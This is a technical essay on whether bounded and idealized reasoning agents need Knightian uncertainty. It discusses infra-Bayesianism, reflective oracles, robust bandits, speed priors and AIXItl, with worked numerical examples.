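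The proof adapts the market from logical induction. Each model has gamblers who bet against forecasts that fall outside it. If the forecaster gives repetition a probability of 0.7, a gambler can pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the repetition occurs, and make 30 cents whatever the odd bits are. Because the models are convex, any forecast outside a model allows a bet that is profitable on average under every distribution in the model. The forecaster chooses forecasts at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such forecasts exist. Each gambler can then win only a limited amount in total, so the forecaster cannot keep pricing repetition at 70 cents.

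Although its hypotheses are incomplete, the forecaster still issues a single complete probability distribution at each step. That distribution gives every odd bit a definite probability, but the theorem guarantees nothing about those probabilities. An agent that maximized expected utility under these forecasts would act like any other Bayesian. Knightian uncertainty affects decisions only if the agent uses the sets themselves.

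### Weights between hypotheses, worst cases within them

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel to make decisions from the sets. They introduced it online under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions. To evaluate a plan, the agent finds the plan's lowest expected utility within each set and averages these minimums using the prior weights:

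value of a plan = Σ w(H) · min E_p(U), with the minimum over all p in H and the sum over all hypotheses H.

For example, an agent has just seen a 1, and the next bit is in an even-numbered position. Hypothesis R, with weight 3/4, is that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Hypothesis N, with weight 1/4, leaves every bit open. A ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is 1 is worth $1 under R and, in the worst case, nothing under N, so its value is 3/4 × $1 + 1/4 × $0 = $0.75. By the same calculation, a ticket on 0 is worth nothing. The weights express the agent's Bayesian uncertainty, and the open range within N expresses its Knightian uncertainty.

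The agent can also merge its hypotheses into one set. It picks one distribution from each hypothesis, averages them using the weights, and collects the averages from every possible choice. Here, the probability of a 1 ranges from 3/4 to 1 in the merged set, and the lowest value of each ticket is unchanged. But an agent whose only hypothesis was that this probability lies between 3/4 and 1 would value the tickets identically. For a single bet, the division between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on how the agent lists its hypotheses.

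*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game in which using sets changes the decision. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them. The player can bet on yes or no, gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or refuse to bet.

Bob is a Bayesian with one distribution over the answers and over which question Omega asks, and he assumes that his choice of bet affects neither. Whichever question he hears, he must give one of the two answers, yes or no, a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. But Omega foresees his bets and, whenever it can, asks a question he will get wrong. Bob wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens 1/4 of the time, so he actually loses an average of 47.5 cents per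 round (1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475).

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian whose hypothesis is a set of distributions covering every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever bets she plans, the set includes a distribution under which Omega picks the question she will get wrong. Betting therefore loses money in the worst case, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss by giving weight to the hypothesis that Omega responds to his bets. The essay describes this as an odd causal structure to assume, but a Bayesian who thought of it in advance could learn to refuse.

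Updating on evidence is more complicated for Ingrid than for Bob. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In the "copy" environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the "reverse heads" environment, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. After tails, it should say "tails", because that increases its reward in one environment and makes no difference in the other. The only open question is what it should say after heads.

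| Planned response to heads | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails" even after heads. If the coin comes up heads and the agent conditions each environment on that result, either response might earn 1 or 0. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it must remember what it would have expected from the branch that didn't happen, which a Bayesian can forget. This value is 0.5 in the copy environment and 0.25 in the other. For this reason, each distribution in a full infra-Bayesian hypothesis has a constant attached, and its probabilities can add up to less than 1.

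### Whether an ordinary mixture can learn half a pattern

This machinery would be less necessary if an ordinary mixture could learn partial rules. Lattimore and colleagues showed that the normalized mixture does learn computable rules that fix certain bits exactly, though the unnormalized mixture can fail to.

Their proof also explains the difference. Some programs have printed the data so far and are about to break the rule. Since the rule is computable, we can cut off each program's output right after its first mistake, which leaves a program that prints one finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of the programs that print the current string and stop becomes negligible compared with that of all the programs that print it. Changing the last bit of a string changes the weight of the stopping programs by at most a constant factor. The programs that print the wrong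 bit therefore lose almost all their weight relative to those that print the right one.

The probability of the wrong bit therefore goes to zero in both versions of the mixture. So on the sequences where the plain mixture fails, almost all of the shortfall on the right bit is probability that the mixture assigns to neither bit.

This is awkward for Wyeth and Hutter's reading of missing probability as ignorance. On such a sequence, their agent would repeatedly return to Knightian uncertainty about a bit that, according to Lattimore and colleagues, any child would quickly learn to predict. That uncertainty would come from programs that stop printing, not from anything unpredictable in the bit.

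The positive result covers only rules for which a program can work out, at every point along the actual sequence, whether the rule makes a prediction. It excludes, for example, a rule that goes through a list of programs, predicting a 1 for each program that halts and making no prediction for the others, because no program can compute when that rule will abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules. They also left open how fast the normalized mixture learns, and whether it can learn rules that give only the odds of a bit.

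Even so, the result weakens Kosoy's argument, because it shows that a prior can assign probability 1 to something false about the whole world and still predict part of it well. Every hypothesis in the normalized mixture is complete in that it covers the odd bits too, and perhaps none of them fits the sequence, yet the mixture learns the regular half.

### An oracle for machines that use the same oracle

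A simple way to try to extend this result to odds is to add a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the mixture's forecasts on the odd bits. The hypothesis and the mixture would then have the same loss on the odd bits. If the hypothesis had weight w, the mixture's total log loss could exceed the hypothesis's by at most log(1/w) bits. All of that excess would come from the even bits, so the mixture would have to learn the rule.

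But the mixture's forecasts are too hard for any of its hypotheses to compute. Giving every program access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, doesn't help, because the mixture becomes more powerful too and the programs still can't compute its forecasts. Kusum notes that the same is true of every oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

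Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the gap with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. It answers questions of the form "Is the chance that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?", where the machine may toss coins and consult the same oracle. A machine could therefore query whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the chance is exactly p. For this machine, it answers yes half the time, so the machine outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can answer consistently for all machines at once.

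Reflective oracles were designed for game theory. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes. Players who share a reflective oracle can reason about each other without this regress, and they choose each side half the time, the game's standard solution.

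A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may assign output 1 any probability from 1/2 to 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as redistributing the probability of not halting. Every machine then corresponds to a distribution whose probabilities sum to 1. Different oracles can redistribute the probability of not halting differently, so the method involves the same kind of arbitrary choice as normalization.

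A predictor that consults the oracle can belong to its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues construct one that gives every string at least as much probability as the weighted average of all machines that consult the oracle. Putnam's argument, which defeats every computable predictor, doesn't work against this one. A machine can be built to output whichever bit the predictor gives less probability, but when the two probabilities are equal, the oracle's answer is random. The machine's output is then a coin toss, and the predictor's forecast of 1/2 is correct.

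This predictor shows that an agent's hypotheses don't always have to be simpler than the agent. On AXRP, Kosoy objected that the method is "very fragile" when several agents have to model each other, because they must agree in advance on the oracle and the prior.

### A single mixture that respects every computable interval

Kusum uses the reflective predictor to carry out the copying strategy for a large class of incomplete models. Each model consists of two computable functions, l and u, which take any history and give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. For the repeated bits, l is 0 and u is 1 at odd positions, and both equal the previous bit at even positions. A model can also leave a bit partly open, for example by setting l to 0.7 and u to 1.

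Let d_t be the distance between the predictor's forecast at step t and the interval from l to u, so that d_t is 0 if the forecast lies inside. For every distribution that respects the bounds, however hard it is to compute, Kusum proves that

2 · E[Σ d_t²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2.

The sum runs over the infinite sequence, and E is the average under the true distribution. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the bounds. Because the sum is finite with probability 1, the forecasts converge to the intervals.

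For example, if K + C is 500, the expected sum of the squared distances is at most about 173. Each forecast that misses its interval by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 17,300, even if the sequence never ends. Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers more general models but gives no such bound.

The proof compares the predictor with a clipped version of itself, which makes the same forecast unless that forecast lies outside the interval, in which case it forecasts the nearest end of the interval. A machine with access to the oracle can compute the original forecast and the interval, so the clipped version is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The clipped version takes at most K + C bits to describe, where C is a constant, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the clipped version's by at most K + C bits.

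Whenever clipping changes the forecast, it reduces the expected loss. If the predictor assigns probability 0.4 to a 1 and the interval runs from 0.7 to 1, the clipped forecast is 0.7. The reduction is about 0.27 bits if the true probability is 0.7, and about 0.63 bits if it is 0.9. If d is the distance from the predictor's forecast to the interval, the expected reduction is at least 2d²/ln 2 bits wherever in the interval the true probability lies. Since the reductions can't add up to more than K + C bits, the squared distances have a finite expected sum.

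The argument never assigns probabilities to the distributions that an interval allows. The two forecasts are identical on the odd bits, so those bits cancel out of the comparison. With minor changes, the proof also covers bounds on an event involving the next m bits, such as the event that most of them are ones.

Kusum proves that the predictor's forecasts for the unrestricted bits are calibrated on every sequence. If the predictor keeps giving forecasts close to 70%, about 70% of those bits are ones. After it has learned the repeated bits, its forecasts for them are all close to 0 or 1, so the forecasts in between concern only the odd bits. A long record of frequencies therefore supports those probabilities, which resembles what Knight required of a measurable chance.

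No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, the predictor that uses the oracle would be computable and would learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. At best, the oracle is limit computable, like the conditional forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture, and Wyeth and colleagues show that such an oracle exists. But Kosoy's argument was about bounded agents, which can run neither this predictor nor Solomonoff's. Kusum's theorem also does not settle whether the ordinary normalized mixture can learn rules that give only odds.

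Kusum's predictor therefore shows that an agent can learn an incomplete model without having incomplete hypotheses or Knightian uncertainty. The incomplete model appears only in the statement of the theorem, and the agent always has a single distribution. An agent that uses less compute may not need sets of distributions for simple prediction either. Kosoy notes that if the task is only to predict the next bit, an existing technique for combining experts who sometimes abstain covers the example of the repeated bits.

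The case for using the sets themselves is stronger when the agent acts. Kusum's results cover a predictor that watches a sequence, not a player like Bob, whose bets affect which question Omega asks.

### The cost of finding the worst case

Incomplete hypotheses can help agents with limited computing power only if those agents have enough of it to use them. The proof of the 2017 theorem establishes only that a suitable forecaster exists, not how much computation it needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies the computation required in a simple decision problem.

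In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of outcome distributions. An adversary picks the true hypothesis at the start and, after each choice of arm, picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that arm. The learner sees the outcome and gets a reward that is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

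An arm's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. Let V* be the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret after T rounds is

R = T · V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

Suppose one arm pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average and another pays between 0.5 and 0.6. Then V* is 0.5, and a learner that earns 0.5 per round has no regret, even if the first arm would have paid 0.9. This standard is modest, but it is the right one for an agent with no idea what the adversary will choose.

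Kosoy and Pathak find an efficient learner for one linear case. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, which may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome, with a condition that keeps the solutions from barely touching the edge of the outcome ball. The learner's running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Its regret over T rounds is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the regret per round to about a tenth. No learner can improve on √T, because the problem includes an ordinary bandit problem with the same known limit.

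The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of the combinations of arms and average outcomes it considers plausible. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes implausible outcomes count for less, and plays the arm with the highest score. When the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, which happens only about log T times, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The learner may never discover all the true equations, but it doesn't need to learn about outcomes that the adversary never uses.

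Choosing the arm takes the most computation, because the learner must find the arm whose worst case is best. In the linear case, finding each worst case can be rewritten as a maximization, so the whole task becomes a single maximization that a known algorithm solves to any accuracy in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak first found a learner with regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved the regret to order √T.

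Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time solution would also give one for a large class of problems, including many that have resisted decades of effort. The problem becomes hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. A simplex is a natural shape for outcomes, because the possible probabilities for a finite list of results form one. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations allow slightly more complicated interactions between the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis. It remains easy if the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, because the learner only has to consider the simplex's corners.

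In all three hard cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the arm with the best guaranteed value. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which finding that arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

These results are not a reason to prefer ordinary methods. When the truth may lie outside the hypotheses, the usual approach is to make no assumptions about the environment and compete with the best strategy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this is often computationally intractable too, even in problems that are easy when the truth is among the hypotheses.

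But they do limit what incomplete hypotheses can achieve. A set of distributions may be much easier to describe than any of its members, while its worst member takes too much computation to find. In the linear case, the learner can make the error in its calculation as small as it needs. In the hard cases, it might know its hypotheses and their weights exactly and still not know the guaranteed value of an arm, even though that value is the result of a fully specified computation. An agent that adopts incomplete hypotheses because it cannot compute the world may therefore still face logical uncertainty about their worst cases.

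## What happens to the distinction under a time limit

Kosoy's agent would have Knightian uncertainty even if it could finish every calculation. In the 2014 proposal, all the Knightian uncertainty comes from the expectation under Solomonoff's mixture, which no program can finish calculating. A critic can reply that the proposal's agent has chosen an impossible standard, and that its Knightian uncertainty would disappear if it chose a standard it could compute.

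The success of this reply depends on whether the time limit applies to the agent or to the hypotheses. If the agent is limited, the ideal stays the same and the agent approximates it as closely as it can. Limiting the hypotheses gives the agent a different prior, perhaps one whose expectations it can calculate.

### Cutting off the programs

The 2014 proposal was to replace the uncomputable expectation with a series of computable ones by stopping every program in the mixture after a fixed running time. A program can read only a limited number of its own bits in that time, so the agent has a finite number of cases to run and can finish the sum.

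Some programs keep predicting forever, while others eventually stall. A cutoff leaves both with an unfinished history. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward at step t counts for 2^(−t), so a whole future is worth at most 1. A steady program has a weight of 1/2, and a slow program and a stuck program have weights of 1/4 each. At the cutoff, the steady program has printed ten rewards and the others have printed three each. The remaining rewards are worth at most 1/1,024 after ten steps and 1/8 after three, so the expectation is uncertain by 1/2 × 1/1,024 + 1/4 × 1/8 + 1/4 × 1/8, or about 0.063.

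With a much later cutoff, the slow program catches up and the uncertainty falls to about 0.031. It stays there, because the stuck program never prints a fourth reward. Until the slow program resumes, the agent can't tell the two programs apart by running them.

The 2014 proposal was to value each unfinished history by its worst continuation. Together with the discount on later rewards, this gives the agent a single number at every cutoff, the bottom of its interval. As the cutoff moves later, this number rises towards the Choquet value that Wyeth and Hutter later studied. The cutoff affects only how long the agent computes, not the quantity it approximates, and the stuck programs still leave a gap.

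An agent could instead make the time limit part of its hypotheses. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines a mixture of only those environments whose programs have at most l bits and need at most t steps. The agent can calculate every expectation under this mixture exactly, so the interval shrinks to a single value. But evaluating the mixture takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, or about 10^18 for programs of up to 40 bits with a million steps each.

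The result can also be disappointing. At chess, an agent that planned with this mixture and had about 2^l times as long to think would outplay any brute-force player limited to t steps. But a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

### Limiting the agent

Levin search is a standard way to run every program without knowing which ones will finish. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − length of p) steps, so a program's time halves with each extra bit of length and doubles with each new phase. A program of 20 bits that needs 1,024 steps, or 2^10, finishes in phase 30, and by the end of that phase the search has taken about 62 billion steps. If the program needed twice as many steps, it would finish one phase later,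 and the total would roughly double.

The search suits problems like factoring a large number, where a proposed answer is easy to check. Once some program prints the right factors, the agent can ignore the programs still running. The agent can't check an expectation this way, because any program still running could change it.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an agent that computes a useful approximation to Solomonoff's mixture. It gives each n-bit program beginning a fraction 2^(−n) of its computing time and predicts from the output so far. This predictor competes with every rival that is both short and fast, and its extra running time is exponential only in the rival's length. Waiting for its estimates to settle takes far longer, because the running times of the slowest n-bit programs that eventually halt grow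 faster than any computable function of n.

Waiting for a machine to halt is more informative when the agent knows the longest that a halting machine can run. Among five-state Turing machines that halt when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. An agent that knows this can run any five-state machine on a blank tape for that many steps and, if it is still running, conclude that it will never halt. This method fails for six-state machines because some of them take far too many steps to simulate before they halt.

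*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, an agent with limits of l bits on program length, t steps on each program's computing time per turn, and a separate limit on proof length. Each program it considers outputs an action and an estimate of the program's own expected reward. Before its first turn, AIXItl checks every proof up to the length limit and keeps the programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their expected reward. On each turn, it runs each of these programs for t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

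These estimates are proven lower bounds on the expected reward under the full, uncomputable mixture. AIXItl therefore acts on the lower end of the 2014 proposal's expectation interval, or on the closest bound that short programs and short proofs can establish, and its time limit widens the interval.

By these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within its limits with a short enough proof that it never overestimates its performance. Each turn takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, and the initial search through the proofs usually takes much longer. AIXItl follows a mediocre program over a better one if only the mediocre one has a high estimate backed by such a proof. Some programs never overestimate their performance but have no short proof of this, or no proof at all.

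Another approach keeps an ideal that no program can compute but removes the hypotheses that stall. A mixture of only the computable distributions has no missing probability. In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, Wyeth (2026) proved that a program can converge on such a mixture for a suitable choice of weights, although Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that none could. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever the agent stops it, and its answers converge in the limit.

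Wyeth's algorithm turns every program into a computable distribution. It treats the program's output as ever narrower bounds on the probabilities of more and more strings, and checks that these bounds are consistent. A program that computes a genuine distribution passes every check and remains unchanged. If a program stalls or outputs inconsistent bounds, the algorithm keeps the bounds it already has and uses a fixed rule to choose a distribution that satisfies them. The algorithm can't distinguish a stalled program from a slow one, so its choice remains provisional, and it revises the distribution if another bound arrives.

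Suppose a program outputs only that the first bit is 0 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and then stalls. One rule Wyeth suggests gives as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order, so it sets the probability to 0.4. An agent that treated the missing output as ignorance would keep the whole range. Wyeth's mixture leaves no missing probability to interpret, but only because a convention has already assigned it, much as normalization does. The mixture also doesn't help with the 2014 agent's problem, because that agent never has a guaranteed bound on the error of its current estimates.

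### A prior that charges for running time

To close the interval, the agent needs a prior under which slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. It uses the phases of the search described above and gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i):

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Sᵢ(x), summed over the phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs that print x within the time that phase i allows them.

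A program that succeeds in one phase also succeeds in all later ones. If a 3-bit program prints x in 4 steps, it first succeeds in phase 5, and its total contribution is 2^(−3) × (2^(−5) + 2^(−6) + …) = 2^(−7). If it needed 1,024 steps, it would first succeed in phase 13 and contribute 2^(−15). Taking 256 times as long means it contributes 1/256 as much. In Solomonoff's mixture, the 3-bit program would have a weight of 2^(−3) in both cases.

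This penalty puts a known limit on what the agent has yet to discover. No phase can add more than its own weight, so after k phases, the later ones together can add at most 2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + … = 2^(−k). The agent no longer has to know whether a program will ever finish, because a program that finishes very late can add almost nothing.

| Phases completed | Most that later phases can add | Steps taken |
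|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 258 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 18,434 |
| 20 | about one in a million | about 40 million |
| 107 | 2^(−107) | about 3 × 10^34 |

The step counts use Filan and colleagues' formula, 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 for k phases. Schmidhuber's rougher estimate, in which each phase takes about twice as many steps as the one before, is 2^(k+1), or about 2,000 steps for ten phases. Either way, ten phases take little computation and leave less than 0.001 unresolved.

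That is enough for an agent with no data, but an agent with a history has to divide by the history's probability. Suppose the search finds a 40-bit program that prints the agent's history in 2^21 steps. The program first succeeds in phase 61 and contributes 2^(−40) × 2^(−60) = 2^(−100). At the end of that phase, the later phases could still add up to 2^(−61), which is 2^39 times as much. So even with a program that fits its data, the agent has an expectation interval that still runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

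After 100 phases, the possible additions have fallen to 2^(−100), the same as the known program's contribution, so the interval can still be 1/2 wide. The agent needs 107 phases to bring the width below 1/100. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would finish phase 61 in under five minutes and phase 107 in about a billion years. It would spend almost all of that time ruling out other programs that might fit the history.

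The computation time depends on how predictable the history is. Filan and colleagues show that if a fast program prints the data, the agent can keep its approximation accurate in polynomial time as the history grows. For a record of coin tosses, each toss requires about two more phases, which roughly quadruples the computation. The earlier record of 100,000 tosses would need about 200,000 phases. The agent could never prove the bounds it needed for that record under the 2014 proposal. It could eventually calculate them under the speed prior, but no physical agent could run long enough to finish.

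A prior with better guarantees can be even slower to compute. When an agent uses Schmidhuber's prior to predict a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, its mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of predictions. Filan and colleagues could not prove a useful guarantee for this prior on random sources in general. They define a variant that penalizes program length less heavily and prove that it also learns any random source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. But for the variant, their bound on what remains to be computed after k phases is roughly 1/k instead of 2^(−k). Reducing that bound below 0.001 takes a thousand phases, or more than 10^304 steps.

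### The gap below every ideal

Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can closely approximate either speed prior in polynomial time. Their argument is a version of Putnam's with a time limit. If a fast program could approximate the prior, another fast program could print a sequence that the prior gets wrong at every step. This contradicts the prior's guarantee of making only a few mistakes on any sequence that a fast program prints. Leike and Hutter use a similar argument to show that AIXI is uncomputable. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment could simulate AIXI and reward the agent only when its action differed from the simulated one.

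So the remainder can arise even when the ideal is computable. As Kosoy argued, a predictor without a reflective oracle generally needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses. An agent limited to polynomial time falls short of the speed prior, just as every computable agent falls short of Solomonoff's mixture. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, though, the speed prior can be computed to any accuracy if the agent is given enough extra time.

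Work that preceded logical induction shows in more detail what extra time can do. It divides the search for a bounded version of Solomonoff's predictor into three levels of difficulty. An environment is a program that answers each numbered question with 0 or 1. The predictor has about A(n)² steps for question n, where A(n) is a fast-growing function, and is compared with programs that have about A(n) steps.

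At the easiest level, the environment answers question n within A(n + 1) steps. If A(n) = 2^(3^n), for example, the answer to question 3 may take 2^81 steps, while the predictor has about 2^54, so it has to guess. But the answers to questions 1 and 2 take at most 2^27 steps, so the predictor can work those out and learn from them. At the middle level, the environment answers every question eventually, but with no deadline. At the hardest level, it may never answer some questions, and only the answered ones count towards the predictor's score. For example, the environment might search for a proof or a refutation of each mathematical statement, and search forever if the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

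The easiest level is almost completely solvable, but one of the most valuable properties a predictor can have at that level is provably impossible at the middle level.

Knight's 1921 test also gives different results at these levels. At the easiest level, a question is like a remote digit of pi, because the agent has a complete record of earlier answers. Without deadlines, the record contains only the questions the environment has answered so far, and these may not be typical of the ones that take longer. Program D from the four-program example never halts, so it would never enter the record.

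### Choosing a computable prior

With a computable prior, an agent can close its expectation interval in principle. But it still needs a reason to adopt that prior.

Schmidhuber's reason is the postulate that the total probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute, using the most efficient method of computing everything, should be inversely proportional to t. This postulate is about which data are likely, and an agent's lack of time is not evidence for it.

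The claim also has a drawback if the world contains slow processes. Suppose a 100-bit program prints n bits of data in n³ steps. The speed prior's total log loss is then at most about 200 + 3 · log n bits, or 260 bits for a million bits of data. If the program needs 2^n steps instead, the limit is about 200 + n bits. An agent that treats every bit as a fair coin toss loses only n bits, so this limit doesn't guarantee that the speed prior does better than guessing. Solomonoff's mixture would lose at most about 100 bits in either case, but no agent can compute its predictions.

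Sterkenburg objects more broadly that, for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture. Calling a prior an approximation to the mixture is therefore no argument in its favour. Two approximations may also disagree forever, even on data from a computable source. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth drew from this in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory answer the problem of uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and the problem of choosing a machine by pointing out that different versions of the mixture agree in the limit. They can't give both answers, because the computable approximations need not agree in the limit.

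Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length on a machine that can look up everything the agent already knows, so a predictor counts as short if the agent could easily find it. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than the resulting mixture only if its code contains further information about the data. But their theorem assumes unlimited computing time, and they leave the trade-off between time and data to other work. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how heavily an agent's prior should penalize slow programs.

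The 2014 remainder thus depends on both the agent and the standard. Some of it is left under any time limit, however long, if the standard is Solomonoff's mixture, but enough time removes it if the standard is a computable prior. Even then, two agents with different computable priors could finish their calculations with expectations of 0.3 and 0.7, and no further calculation would show which to prefer. An agent with no basis for choosing between the priors would again face Knightian uncertainty because, as Aaronson noted, Bayes' rule doesn't specify a starting point.

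### What a finite ensemble leaves out

An agent often has only a short list of models. Suppose three models give a pump a 10%, 12% and 11% chance of failing this year, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The weighted average is 10.75%. The spread, from 10% to 12%, is the range of averages the agent could get by changing the weights.

The average expresses the agent's Bayesian uncertainty about which model is right. The spread represents Knightian uncertainty only for an agent that trusts the list of models but, like Cuzzolin's gambler, has no basis for weighting them. If the agent has good reasons for its weights, even a spread from 10% to 90% involves no Knightian uncertainty.

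The models can also all be far off when their spread is narrow. Suppose all three leave out the same hypothesis, such as a manufacturing fault, and it should have a weight of 1/5. If the fault makes failure 90% likely, the correct average is 4/5 × 10.75% + 1/5 × 90% = 26.6%. If the omitted hypothesis is instead that someone has replaced the pump with one that can't fail, the correct average is 8.6%. Both numbers lie outside the spread, so the spread gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the correct average.

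The agent could put valid bounds on the correct probability if it knew how much weight it had left out. If that weight is v and the models' average is a, the correct probability lies between (1 − v) · a and (1 − v) · a + v. For v = 1/5, the range is 8.6% to 28.6%. The speed prior's limit of 2^(−k) can be used as v, and in the four-program example, v was the combined weight of the two unfinished programs. Most ensembles have weights that add up to 1 and no estimate of v.

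Even a small v can become important once data arrive, as with programs that have not yet printed the agent's history. If an omitted hypothesis deserved a weight of 1/1,000 at the start and made the data a thousand times likelier than the three models did, it now deserves about half the total weight. The three models may agree as closely as before, and the only warning sign is how badly they predicted the data.

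Neural networks that learn to imitate a mixture can have gaps of this kind. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a predictor can be nearly perfect on average and still fail in a rare environment. Suppose an opening string has a probability of 2^(−20) under the mixture, and after it a network assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next 10,000 bits of one particular continuation. This raises the network's average log loss by less than 0.01 bits in total, so training does little to correct it. But in an environment that always produces this opening and continuation, the network does no better than chance on all 10,000 bits. Several networks trained on similar data could share the flaw and agree closely on the wrong probabilities.

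## Whether a bounded reasoner can tell the two kinds apart

More computing time reduces some of an agent's uncertainty but not all of it. An agent with an hour to use for either gathering data or calculating would like to know which kind of uncertainty it has. The obvious test is to ask which activity would help, since observation reduces uncertainty about the world and calculation reduces uncertainty from limited computation. An agent can find out how many balls in Ellsberg's urn are black by emptying the urn, but not by arithmetic, whereas it can work out a remote digit of pi by arithmetic alone.

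The 2014 proposal needs such a test because an agent has to identify the computational part of its uncertainty before it can treat that part as Knightian. An agent that assigns a single probability to each proposition doesn't need the test.

### Betting on a number plate

In simple cases the test works well. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) imagines a walker whose friend sees the number plate 7614829 on a passing car and offers 10 to 1 odds against the number being prime. The walker can't factor it in their head but can estimate the chances. About 6% of numbers this size are prime, and ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22%. A $1 bet that the number is prime therefore gains 0.22 × $10 − 0.78 × $1 = $1.42 on average. The walker should accept, even though the number turns out to be composite (271 × 28,099).

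A few minutes of division would help, but looking at the plate for longer wouldn't, since the number already determines the answer. Another of Kosoy's examples is the open question of whether an odd perfect number exists. A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors. If no odd one exists, no finite search can confirm that, and there may be no proof either. Thinking may therefore never reduce the uncertainty, as with program D, even though the question is purely mathematical.

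Observation can also replace calculation. Engineers can find a wing's lift by solving the equations of airflow or by testing a model in a wind tunnel, and either reduces their uncertainty. But observation is often a poor substitute. Someone choosing from 50 items to find the most valuable set that fits in a suitcase learns little from trying a few thousand sets at random, because there are about 10^15 possible sets. Peter Bossaerts, Nitin Yadav and Carsten Murawski argued in 2019 that in many decisions, random sampling combined with Bayes' rule is an ineffective way to reduce uncertainty.

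One could fix the test by defining uncertainty about the world as the uncertainty that would remain for an observer with the same evidence and unlimited computing power. The definition is clear, but a bounded agent can't apply it directly because it has no access to such an observer.

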